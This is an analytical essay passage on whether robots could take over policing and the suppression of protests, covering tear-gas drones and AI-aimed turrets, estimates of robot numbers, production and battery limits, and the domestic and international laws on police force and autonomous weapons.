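There seems to be no separate count of injuries from the Gaza drones. CounterVortex reports the commission's figure of 3,098 Palestinians injured in 2018 by bullet fragments, rubber-coated bullets or direct hits from gas canisters. That figure includes canisters from every kind of launcher and leaves out people who only breathed the gas.

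Israeli police began using the drones inside the country in 2022, first against Bedouin citizens protesting in the Negev and later at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights call the weapon inherently inaccurate and warn that a capsule could hit someone on the head or in the eye. The operator may see exactly who is throwing stones through the drone's camera, and can release the capsules one at a time. But the gas drifts and will also reach people nearby, so better perception would do little to limit the force to the person throwing stones.

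In India, Haryana state police dropped tear gas from drones on 13 February 2024 to stop farmers marching towards Delhi (Telangana Today, *Police lob teargas shells as farmers break Haryana barricades, pelt stones*, 2024). A police spokesperson said that officers used gas when protesters threw stones (Udayavani, *‘Delhi Chalo’*). At least 110 farmers were injured at two border points (Nagpal and Rahar, *Day of drama as farmers meet resistance at Haryana border*, 2024), and The Tribune (2024) reported 24 injured police. Again, nobody separated the injuries caused by drones from those caused by water cannon, batons and gas fired from the ground. One 17-year-old used kites to bring the drones down, according to the People's Archive of Rural India. An army's drones would need to survive much worse than kites, so military machines would be more than tough enough for police work.

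The most recent case is from Albania. Anadolu's *8 injured, 3 arrested as protesters clash with police in Albanian capital* reports that protesters in Tirana threw stones and Molotov cocktails at police on 28 November 2026, and police responded with water cannon and tear gas. Some of the gas reportedly came from drones. Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* reported that a device on a crashed drone carried the name of Specrys, the Israeli company whose launch system Israel's security forces buy. 24 ore's *Dronët me gaz lotsjellës* (2026) describes gas at about four in the afternoon, after the protesters had withdrawn to Skanderbeg Square. If that is accurate, the police kept using gas after people had complied, and AI played no part in that failure. OBCT's *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026) reports that dozens of people were injured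 in the weekend's clashes and one protester was in critical condition, but it doesn't attribute the injuries to drones.

Remote-controlled turrets come closer to using force selectively. In 2022 the Israeli army put two above the al-Aroub refugee camp in the West Bank and others in Hebron. They can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and they use AI to track targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). Soldiers in a guard tower choose the target and the ammunition. The maker, Smart Shooter, says the turrets can follow one person in a crowd and lock onto a particular part of the body. The army says this lets soldiers aim at less sensitive areas and avoid bystanders.

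Residents of al-Aroub, however, told reporters that the turrets fired without warning and had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas, so that people kept their doors and windows shut. Both accounts could be true. A turret that can hit a man in the thigh with a sponge-tipped bullet is still no more selective than any other launcher when it fires gas. The army said that the Hebron turret would fire only sponge-tipped bullets during its trial, according to AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*. Such bullets have caused serious injuries elsewhere. Injury figures for the turrets would help settle whether better aim has made people safer, but none seem to have been published.

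### Rulers who don't mind hurting bystanders

A defender of the carry-over argument has an obvious reply to this, because a ruler who is willing to hurt bystanders doesn't need to pick out anyone and wouldn't worry that only one flag in six is correct.

Indiscriminate force sometimes suppresses resistance instead of provoking more. The Chinese army killed at least hundreds of people in Beijing in June 1989, and no protest movement of that size has returned since. Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages it had not, and found that insurgent attacks fell more in the shelled villages.

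Using force against a crowd can fail badly. On 30 November 2013, Ukrainian riot police beat a few hundred mostly young protesters in Kyiv. The next day, hundreds of thousands of people filled the city centre, and the president fled within three months. In Gaza, people were still demonstrating near the border in September 2019, after a year and a half of much heavier force than tear gas.

Stathis Kalyvas explains one reason for such failures in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). Threats work by giving people a reason to obey. If the government hurts people more or less at random, staying at home doesn't protect them, so they may as well join the other side, particularly if it can protect them. This suggests that indiscriminate force should succeed when the opposition can't protect anyone or when people still have a safe way to keep out of trouble. Gassing a square leaves them a safe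 option, because they can avoid the square.

Limited force can shrink a protest or enlarge it, depending on how many new people each injury brings out. Suppose that robots attack the crowd of 10,000 and injure 100 peaceful people, and that fear keeps 1,000 of the crowd at home the next day. The protest will still grow if each injured person's story brings out more than ten new people. A bruise that nobody filmed probably won't do that, but a video of a robot breaking an old woman's arm could easily bring out many more.

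Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, partly, they argue, because attacks on peaceful people can make soldiers and police change sides. Loyal robots wouldn't change sides, so a ruler who had them could stay in power after some massacres that would have brought down his predecessors. But workers could still strike, foreign governments could still impose sanctions, and the mechanics who maintain the robots might refuse to work if their own children were among the protesters.

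A more patient ruler could avoid much of the difficulty by not using force in the crowd. His cameras could record the twenty violent people, and a few loyal officials could spend the week checking the footage. The robots would then only have to arrest them at home, though they would still need to hold anyone who struggled.

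## How many robots constant presence would take

Policing a country through constant presence would take far more robots than the handful needed to arrest twenty stone-throwers in their homes, because a robot would have to be nearby whenever something happened.

Keeping one officer on a street corner day and night means filling 168 hours a week. If each officer works 40 hours, that takes 4.2 officers. A robot on duty 80% of the time works about 134 hours a week, so the same corner would need 1.25 robots. Needing fewer robots than officers is the main attraction of using robots for constant presence. Whether that advantage holds depends on how often the robots break down, how long they spend charging, and how they perform on the worst day of the year.

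Breakdowns and losses matter in war too, but an army can plan around them. It can charge and repair all its robots before an attack, and if the enemy surrenders three months later, the campaign has succeeded even if half the robots are wrecked. A police force has to keep operating indefinitely. If vandals, accidents and worn joints destroy 1% of its robots each month (a made-up rate), it has to buy the equivalent of the whole force again about every eight years. It also has to stagger charging so that some robots are always on duty. And while soldiers usually attack a robot because it is in their way, a vandal can wait on a quiet street for one to pass and then throw a blanket over its cameras.

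### Police and soldiers per 1,000 people

In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) compares the numbers of police and soldiers that governments have used to keep order. He measures them relative to the population rather than the number of rebels, because most of the force guards and controls ordinary people. If a hundred guerrillas might turn up in any of a thousand villages, the number of guards needed depends mainly on the number of villages. Quinlivan therefore expects keeping order to take a larger force than fighting. If the same holds for robots, a government could have enough of them to win battles well before it has enough to hold down a hostile population.

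In calm conditions, the ratio of police or troops to residents is low. The United States had about 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 people in the early 1990s, or 3.1 including civilian staff. The American constabulary in occupied Germany had about 2.2 per 1,000, which Quinlivan judges entirely adequate for its limited aims. The UN mission in Cambodia had the same ratio, but it was absent outside the large towns and could not plausibly coerce or protect anyone by itself.

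In severe unrest, Britain has used about 20 full-time security personnel per 1,000 people, roughly nine times the American police ratio. It did so in Malaya in 1952 and in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. India had 5.7 per 1,000 in Punjab, where human rights groups accused its forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. That was still more than twice the American police ratio, so even a brutal campaign took a larger force than ordinary policing.

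The figure of 20 has become a shaky rule of thumb. Quinlivan calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and says that a large force is necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it. According to the foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, the figure rests on some questionable assumptions. The ratio also depends on who is counted. Malaya's would rise from 20 to about 58 if it included the Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or active at any one time.

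Other researchers dispute the method. The Dupuy Institute studied 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War and found that outcomes closely tracked the number of troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won, and some won with fewer. In a country of 340 million, ten to one would mean 340,000 troops if there were 34,000 insurgents. It would require as many troops as Quinlivan's ratio of 20 per 1,000 people only if there were 680,000 insurgents. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* argues that the number needed depends on strategy, and that protecting and coercing a population takes more troops than hunting the enemy.

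These findings conflict less than they seem to, because beating an insurgency is a different goal from keeping every town safe enough for shops to open. Constant presence is closer to the second goal. But a planner who used 20 per 1,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

### The sum for 340 million people

The United States has about 340 million people, so a force of 20 per 1,000 would be 6.8 million people. If each worked 40 hours a week, together they would work 272 million hours. About 2 million robots could cover those hours at 134 hours a week each. The table shows the same calculation for some of Quinlivan's other ratios.

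| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 people | People needed for 340 million | Robots supplying the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| American police, early 1990s | 2.3 | 782,000 | 233,000 |
| Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 1.9 million | 577,000 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 2.2 million | 668,000 |
| Malaya and Northern Ireland | 20 | 6.8 million | 2.0 million |

The figure of 2 million assumes that a robot does as much in an hour as a person. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese robot maker, has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026). If that were also true on the street, 4 million robots would be needed. Soldiers in an emergency also tend to work more than 40 hours a week. At 60 hours, the human force would supply 50% more hours, and matching it would take 3 million robots if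 they were as efficient as people.

Other corrections lower the estimate. Police officers spend part of their week writing reports, training and waiting in court, and software could do much of the writing without any robot. If such tasks took up a third of their hours, the number of robots needed would fall from 2 million to about 1.35 million. Price looks like a smaller obstacle than quantity. MERICS puts the average Chinese humanoid at €36,000 to €62,500, so 2 million would cost roughly €73 billion to €126 billion, which a rich and frightened government could afford.

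### Whether a robot can be on duty 80% of the time

Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. Fast charging can bring a battery to 80% in about 45 minutes, according to GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands*. A robot that runs for three hours on a full battery would get 2.4 hours of work from each quick charge and would be working 76% of the time. The share would be 68% with a two-hour battery and 81% with a four-hour battery. These figures leave out the walk to the charger and all repairs, so an ordinary humanoid in 2026 would be working somewhat less than 80% of the time.

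Manufacturers are trying to increase the hours a robot can work. Galbot rates its S1 for up to eight hours, and the robot changes its own battery (TechRepublic, *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours*). Agility Robotics is aiming for its next Digit robot to work more than 20 hours a day, or more than 83% of the time (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). But that target is for warehouses and factories, where the charger is nearby and nobody tries to hide or damage it.

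Batteries also wear out, after 800 to 1,200 charges according to GlobalSpec. The three-hour robot would charge between seven and eight times a day, so if each quick charge counts as a full one, its battery would last between three and a half and five months. A force of 2 million would need roughly 5 to 7 million new batteries a year. Longer-lasting batteries would greatly reduce that number, and an army with the same robots could avoid most of the replacements by leaving them switched off between campaigns.

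The reliability records are encouraging but short. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, ran its G2 for 140 hours without a break on an electronics production line, with a success rate of 99.9%, according to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*. That is about one week of the duty assumed here. Agility's Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total for customers, about what nine robots would work in a year if each worked 80% of the time. A police force of 2 million robots would work that many hours in about two and a half minutes.

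Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* provides the longest record of daily work, reporting more than 1,250 hours over six months with few hardware failures. That averages about 48 hours a week, much closer to an officer's week than to 134 hours, although the factory's schedule may have set that limit rather than the robot. If police robots could work only 48 hours a week, replacing 6.8 million people would take 5.7 million robots. The forearm failed most often because it packs many moving parts into a small space and gets hot. A robot that grips struggling people would probably strain its forearms more than one that loads sheet metal.

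If police robots needed as much maintenance as the Droid, 2 million of them would require about 250,000 repair crews. If they needed only a tenth as much, 25,000 crews would still have to work during an uprising.

### How long factories would take to build them

Estimates of how many humanoids the world made in 2026 differ widely. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000, while Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports a rival firm's count of nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 from China alone. Counterpoint's later figures, in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), are over 16,000 for the third quarter and over 38,000 for the first nine months.

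The next table shows how long it would take, at three rates of production, to supply the police of one country of 340 million people with robots. It assumes, very generously, that the police get every robot and that none wears out. The last column is for a force with one robot for each of the 6.8 million people.

| Rate of production | 233,000 robots | 2.0 million robots | 6.8 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
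| World output in the third quarter of 2026, about 64,000 a year | 3.6 years | 32 years | 106 years |
| Forecast for 2030, 510,000 a year | 5.5 months | 4 years | 13 years |
| *AI 2027*, end of 2028, a million a month | 1 week | 2 months | 7 months |

The middle forecast is from the market research firm IDC (2026). At the production rate in *AI 2027*, the need for constant presence would hardly delay robotic policing, even if the police got only one robot in ten and had to wait 20 months for 2 million. At IDC's rate, it would delay a force able to handle severe unrest until well into the 2030s. The carry-over argument therefore depends on the industrial explosion as well as the AI, and slower production would delay robotic policing more than robot armies if an army can win with fewer machines.

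Most of the humanoids counted in 2026 output could not do police work even with perfect software, so that output overstates the supply of potential police robots. Counterpoint finds that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, where small models are popular. One of the bestsellers, Unitree's G1, is about as tall as an eight-year-old. UBTech sold the most full-size humanoids in 2025, with 1,079, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). But police robots don't need to look like people, and a machine on wheels may be better for watching a station entrance.

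Current output understates how many robots factories could make. AgiBot took more than two years to build its first 5,000 robots and six months to build the next 10,000, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). AgiBot's head of supply says the main bottleneck is finding profitable uses for robots rather than making them, though chips are also a worry. A large police order would relieve that bottleneck. Counterpoint expects world shipments to roughly triple in 2026, to more than 50,000. If they tripled every year after that, they would reach a million a month in 2031.

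Such growth rates and makers' promises call for caution. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. By September it had built 20,000 in its entire history, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). To reach even the lower figure, it would have had to ship about 25,000 in the last three months of the year.

### The worst night of the year

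On an ordinary day, 233,000 robots could replace 782,000 officers, because either force would have about 186,000 on duty at any moment. Nearly 600,000 officers would be at home, compared with 47,000 robots charging or in workshops.

Suppose an uprising starts in many cities at once one evening. By cancelling all leave, the government could in principle have 782,000 officers on the streets by midnight. Putting them on 12-hour shifts with no days off would then keep 391,000 on duty around the clock, perhaps for a week or two before they are exhausted. The robots, however, were already working nearly all the time. The government might get all 233,000 out at once by putting off repairs and charging, but only for a few hours until their batteries run down.

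To match the human force on that first night, the government needs one robot for each officer, which removes the saving. To match officers working 12-hour shifts, it needs about 489,000 robots, or one for every 1.6 officers. The same applies to the larger force for severe unrest. Two million robots match that force working its normal week, but if everyone in it could be called out together, matching them would take 6.8 million.

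This probably overstates the human advantage, since some officers will be ill, abroad or guarding their own families, and others will sympathise with the crowd. If only 60% of officers turn up, 469,000 robots would match them on the first night. A ruler who buys robots because he expects his police to desert has even less reason to match their full number.

He could also keep spare robots in a warehouse. Once he had bought them, he would pay a little for storage and maintenance instead of a yearly salary for each officer in reserve. The extra 549,000 robots needed to match every officer would cost €20 billion to €34 billion at the prices MERICS gives. Peak demand would therefore delay the date more than it would strain the budget, because factories would have to build two or three times as many robots before the government could do without its officers.

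If millions of general-purpose robots already work in warehouses and on building sites, the government might borrow them for a few days at a time. They would play a role like that of Malaya's Home Guard, whose members outnumbered the full-time force by nearly two to one. This is the best answer to peak demand, but it may fail in a general strike, because the government would need the same robots to keep power stations and food depots running while it also needed them on the streets.

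Armies also have peaks in demand, but an attacking army can choose the day and have every machine charged that morning. Police have to be ready whenever their opponents act.

### Whether cameras can replace robots on the street

Much of a patrol's work is watching, and cameras can watch a street more cheaply than a robot can. If watching took up half of police time (another made-up figure), and cameras and drones did all of it, the 233,000 robots of ordinary policing would fall to about 117,000. Drones could also check a scene first and save a robot the trip if the report is a false alarm.

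Even if cameras do the watching, someone must still make the arrests, and better surveillance can increase their number. If officers now notice one street crime in five and cameras would notice four in five, the police would have four times as many incidents to respond to or ignore. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that human checks on the alerts can also become a bottleneck, so some of the people taken off the street may be needed to review them.

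Distance also sets a minimum number of robots. To reach someone within ten minutes at 60 kilometres an hour, a robot must start within 10 kilometres. Covering the mainland United States this way takes about 30,000 posts, and keeping two robots on duty at each takes 75,000 robots. Police in remote areas don't meet that standard now. Roads also bend, so the real number would be higher. Still, even a camera that perfectly identifies a man beating his wife doesn't shorten the distance help has to travel.

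Governments can avoid some arrests by punishing people remotely. In 2022, local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red, which kept them from travelling to a protest without police having to stop each one. People still had to check the codes at stations and doorways, although automatic gates could take over that job. Freezing a bank account or blocking a train ticket can stop somebody who plans to travel next week, but it can't stop a person already breaking down a door.

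Waiting to arrest protesters at home can save many more robots. Arresting 10,000 protesters at once, with two robots for each arrest, would take 20,000 robots. If cameras identify the protesters and each pair of robots makes four arrests a day, a government can finish in a month with fewer than 170 robots. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a less systematic example in China, where the authorities could not prevent the White Paper protests of November 2022 but later detained or pressured some participants.

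Delaying arrests works only if the government survives long enough to make them. Iran used street cameras to detect women without hijabs, but women kept defying the dress code, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Arresting 3 million protesters at 10,000 a month would take 25 years. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. A ruler with excellent cameras but too few robots to hold the streets could also have to choose between killing protesters and losing power, and robots built for war would make it easier to choose killing.

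## What the law allows in war and at home

A ruler choosing between killing protesters and losing power will probably think about what could happen to him afterwards, and so will the officials who pass on his orders. They will want legal cover, which means written permission for the killing, protection from punishment and lawsuits, and a good chance that a court would uphold both.

Written authority for an act and protection from its legal consequences do not always go together. No rule specifically allowed the Dallas police to kill with a robot in 2016, but a grand jury later declined to charge the officers. President Yoon Suk Yeol had a written martial-law decree in 2024, but South Korea's Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

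Robots might protect commanders from prosecution better than human troops do. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) argues that probably nobody would answer for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon, unless somebody had built or deployed it with the clear intent to commit a crime. Courts can't punish a machine, a commander may not have foreseen what it would do, and American defence contractors generally have immunity for the weapons they design. Human Rights Watch wants such weapons banned because of this gap, which might also lead a commander who fears prosecution to buy them. The gap wouldn't protect a commander who ordered robots to clear a square by gunfire, because his intent would be obvious.

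### A sleeping soldier and a sleeping suspect

In war, it would normally be lawful for a robot to enter a building at night, recognise an enemy soldier in bed and shoot him. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy combatants at any time, including when they are eating or asleep. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects fighters who have surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become helpless through wounds or sickness, but it does not protect them just because they are asleep. If the soldier wakes up and clearly surrenders, the robot must not shoot.

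Suppose there is no war, and the police want the man for three murders. He keeps a pistol in the drawer beside his bed. The same shot would be unlawful, and probably murder, because he threatens nobody while he sleeps. The police have to arrest him. If he wakes up and climbs out of the window unarmed, they may have to let him escape rather than shoot him. The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) rules out potentially lethal force against an escaping suspect who poses no serious and imminent threat to others. The Committee is a body of independent experts that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on these rights.

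The laws of war and policing both require force to be proportionate, but they define this differently. In war, a commander weighs the harm he expects to do to civilians against the military advantage, and enemy soldiers' lives don't count as harm. He may therefore be able to bomb a barracks with 30 sleeping soldiers in it even if a civilian cook will probably die too. In policing, harm to the suspect also counts. If the building held 30 sleeping gang members instead, the police would have to arrest them all, and they couldn't accept the cook's death as a side effect.

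Lawyers disagree about how free soldiers are to kill an enemy they could capture. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, published guidance in 2009 suggesting that soldiers shouldn't kill an enemy when there is plainly no need to. Critics replied that the law of war contains no general duty to capture. Robots could make this dispute matter more. Soldiers who try to capture a sleeping man risk their lives, and few people would blame them for shooting, but an army that sends a robot risks only the robot. If the ICRC is right, a robot army might have to take many more prisoners than a human one, and would need some of the same ability to handle people gently that a police force needs.

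### When police may use force

The basic rules for police are in the UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which set tests of necessity, proportionality and last resort. The principles aren't a treaty, but many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding law, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*.

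- **Necessity.** Police have to try non-violent means first, as far as possible. If the man has locked himself in and nobody else is there, they can talk to him through the door and wait.
- **Proportionality.** The force has to fit the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate aim. If he has only stolen a bottle of whisky, they can't break his arm to get it back.
- **Last resort.** Police can use firearms only against a grave danger to people, and only when milder means aren't enough. They can kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. If he is about to stab the shopkeeper and nothing else will stop him in time, they can shoot.

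A robot has no life to defend, so it can't claim self-defence as an officer can. If robots went into the shop alone and the man threatened only them, the police would rarely have a lawful reason to kill him. Under these rules, the police therefore have much less reason to give guns to robots than to officers, except to protect hostages and other bystanders.

Less-lethal weapons have their own rules. The Human Rights Committee wants governments to have them independently tested and to restrict them to law enforcement officials with suitable training. Police should use them only when less harmful measures have failed or would clearly fail. A remotely controlled robot can meet these conditions if a trained officer operates it. A robot that fires baton rounds autonomously does not easily meet them, because it isn't an official and no trained official has chosen to fire.

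### Robots at demonstrations

The Committee addressed robots at protests in its 2020 comment on the right of peaceful assembly. It accepts remotely controlled weapons "only with great caution", because they may escalate tensions, and it holds the state fully responsible for them. It says that fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force on participants without meaningful human intervention "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly".

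That sentence is strict, but it covers only lethal force at assemblies, so it doesn't apply to a robot that chooses whom to pepper-spray, or one that kills a burglar. The experts seem to have intended a broader rule at first. In 2019 they agreed that the text must prohibit autonomous systems able to deliver lethal or less-lethal force, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee concludes the first reading of its draft general comment* (2019). The final version mentions only lethal force.

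Other parts of the comment would still restrict the pepper-spraying robot. As far as possible, police should direct force only at particular people who are violent or threatening violence, and they shouldn't use force likely to cause more than negligible injury on people who resist passively. If there were good grounds for ending the sit-down protest in the example of 2028 to 2037, the robots that clear it could lawfully carry people to a van but not stun them first. As a rule, disruption alone justifies dispersing a peaceful protest only if it is serious and sustained.

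Courts and governments take the Committee's comments seriously, but the comments don't bind anyone as a treaty does. Even the Covenant binds only the countries that have joined it. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

### Weapons that police can use and armies can't

So far the law looks more permissive for armies than for police, but tear gas is an exception. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its parties to use riot-control agents as a method of warfare but allows them for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. Police who drop tear gas from a drone on farmers in Haryana may therefore break no chemical weapons law, while an army would break it by dropping the same canister into an enemy trench.

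The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare, even though soldiers may also face artillery, because soldiers who see a cloud of gas can't tell at once whether it is harmless and may reply with something much worse. Armies have also used tear gas to drive people out of shelter and shoot them, as American forces did in Vietnam. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using riot-control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine. The treaty's inspectors later found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the Ukrainian front.

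Whether tear gas is legal depends on what it is used for, not who uses it. Soldiers can use it to control a riot, but police fighting in a war can't use it against the enemy. The United States reads the treaty's exception for riot control more broadly than most countries do. A 1975 presidential order, which predates the treaty, lets American forces use riot-control agents in some defensive situations in war, such as when an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack.

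Similarly, an 1899 declaration banned expanding bullets in war, but many police forces prefer them because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit someone behind him. So a government can't assume that whatever is legal for its army is legal for its police, or the reverse. Tear-gas drones, for example, could be legal for a country's police even if they never become legal for its army. This difference also slightly weakens the carry-over argument, because an army that equips its robots only for war has no reason to put gas launchers on them.

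### Rules about autonomy in Washington and Brussels

In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces get them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. These rules are the department's own policy, so it can change them without asking Congress.

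American police have no clear equivalent. A 2018 aviation law forbids anyone to fly a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the aviation regulator's permission, but it doesn't cover robots on the ground. Courts ask whether an officer's use of force was objectively reasonable, usually after somebody has been hurt. In a place without its own rules, a police chief therefore wouldn't need the kind of review that a general would to buy a robot that picks its own targets. But she would have no written permission and little idea of how a court would treat her, and her city might have to pay for her mistakes. That uncertainty may deter a cautious chief as much as a ban would, though it wouldn't stop a reckless one.

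The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, covers police but exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army lends a robot covered by this exemption to the police for a demonstration, the exemption ends because the robot no longer serves only military purposes. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes. A patrol robot that compared every passing face with a watch list would usually be illegal.

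The Act is less useful on the use of force. Its list of high-risk police uses includes lie detectors, tools for judging evidence and software that predicts who will offend, but not machines that grab people. A riot robot without facial recognition might avoid the heaviest duties, unless it counts as high-risk under product-safety rules. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for police uses until as late as December 2027. European police must also obey the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows killing only when it is absolutely necessary.

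A government could abuse the Act's exemption for national security by claiming that its riot robots are a national security system. A court might reject that claim, because the Act's preamble treats law enforcement and public security as separate from national security, but by then the robots might have been on the streets for a year or two.

### American states and cities

North Dakota's 2015 law shows that a legislature can permit armed police drones by accident. The bill's sponsor mainly wanted to make police get a warrant before using drones for surveillance, and his first version would have banned all weapons on police drones. After police lobbying, legislators narrowed the ban to lethal weapons, which left drones with tear gas, electric-shock devices or rubber bullets legal. The law permitted these long before any police force had much use for them, and they remain rare in the United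 States. Virginia's legislature was stricter that year and barred state and local agencies from deploying weaponised drones, with a small exception for a spaceport and naval site.

California's AB 481, in force since 2022, instead requires an elected governing body to publicly approve a written policy before its police can acquire or use certain equipment, and to review that policy every year. The list includes armoured vehicles, tear gas and "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles". The elected body must find that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians. The wording may not cover fully autonomous robots, since a robot that steers itself is arguably not remotely piloted. Cities can add equipment to the list, so they could add these robots themselves.

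AB 481 led directly to the San Francisco votes that Har and Lauer reported. A supervisor had drafted a sentence forbidding the police to use robots for force against any person. The police department struck it out and proposed allowing lethal robots when lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed any other option. The department said it had no plans to put guns on its robots, but might fit them with explosive charges to reach or disorient a violent suspect. On 29 November 2022, the board of supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three, with an amendment allowing only a few senior officers to authorise lethal force by robots. After protests, the board voted on 6 December to prohibit such force and sent the question back to a committee.

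Both sides of the argument about legal delay can use this case. The law worked, because police had to ask for permission in public and the public objected. But the board granted it in one evening and could do so again after a bad enough shooting. Public opinion had already shifted by March 2024, when voters relaxed the city's rules on police drones and surveillance technology, although they didn't approve lethal robots.

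Few general laws on armed police robots seem to have followed. In 2026, Guariglia was still setting out what a good bill would have to contain. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so there won't be a single date when police robots are allowed to use force unless Congress sets one. If one agency in ten allowed it, those 1,800 agencies would be enough to create a market, but not a robotic police force that could replace human enforcers across the country.

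### What Chinese rules allow

China's State Council issued its regulations on police weapons in 1996, and they look dated. They list batons, tear gas, water cannon, riot guns, handcuffs, leg irons and ropes, followed by the equivalent of "and so on". Under the regulations, police should try to keep casualties and damage low. They may use lethal weapons in specified violent emergencies if a warning has no effect, and may skip the warning if there is no time or it would make things worse.

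The regulations neither specifically permit nor ban the use of force by a robot. The open-ended list might let the government add a robot with a baton or a gas launcher as ordinary equipment without passing a new law. A fully autonomous robot would be harder to fit into rules that tell a police officer to judge the danger. The traffic robots in Hangzhou have no power of arrest, so their use hasn't tested whether the regulations allow robots to use force.

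China's People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force that handles riots and other internal security. Since 2018 it has answered only to the Central Military Commission, which also commands the army. If the army had suitable robots, the commission could send them to either force. An American president who wanted to do the same would have to get around laws that keep the army out of policing.

### The treaty talks

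Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. In November the CCW's review conference could have made these elements the basis for negotiating a binding treaty. It instead extended the talks for two years and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

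Most governments wanted a legally binding instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 130 states in favour of one, and 76 ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). But the CCW works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to a transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Activists blamed the United States for blocking stronger language in November.

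The drafts would do little about policing even if everyone accepted them. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, defines lethal autonomous weapon systems broadly enough to include weapons used only to injure people, so a robot that fires baton rounds at targets it selects could be one. But the draft's prohibitions apply the law of armed conflict, and none mentions policing. The September text doesn't seem to have changed this. When presenting it, the group's chair described its rule on human control as a way to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs removed.

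The CCW has always been an unlikely place to make rules for police. Its parties extended it to civil wars in 2001 but expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. They can give a new protocol a wider scope if they all agree. Human Rights Watch wants them to write a treaty that covers law enforcement, preferably in a forum that decides by vote. Amnesty International (2024) told the UN that the debate had concentrated on armies and that autonomous weapons posed "intractable challenges" in policing.

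The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or that otherwise target people. One of the ICRC's reasons is that such weapons might spread to law enforcement, where using them would probably break human rights law. The ban could affect the police indirectly, because armies that couldn't develop these weapons would have none to lend, and a police force that wanted them would have to pay for the whole design itself. The draft report that the ICRC was commenting on had no such ban.

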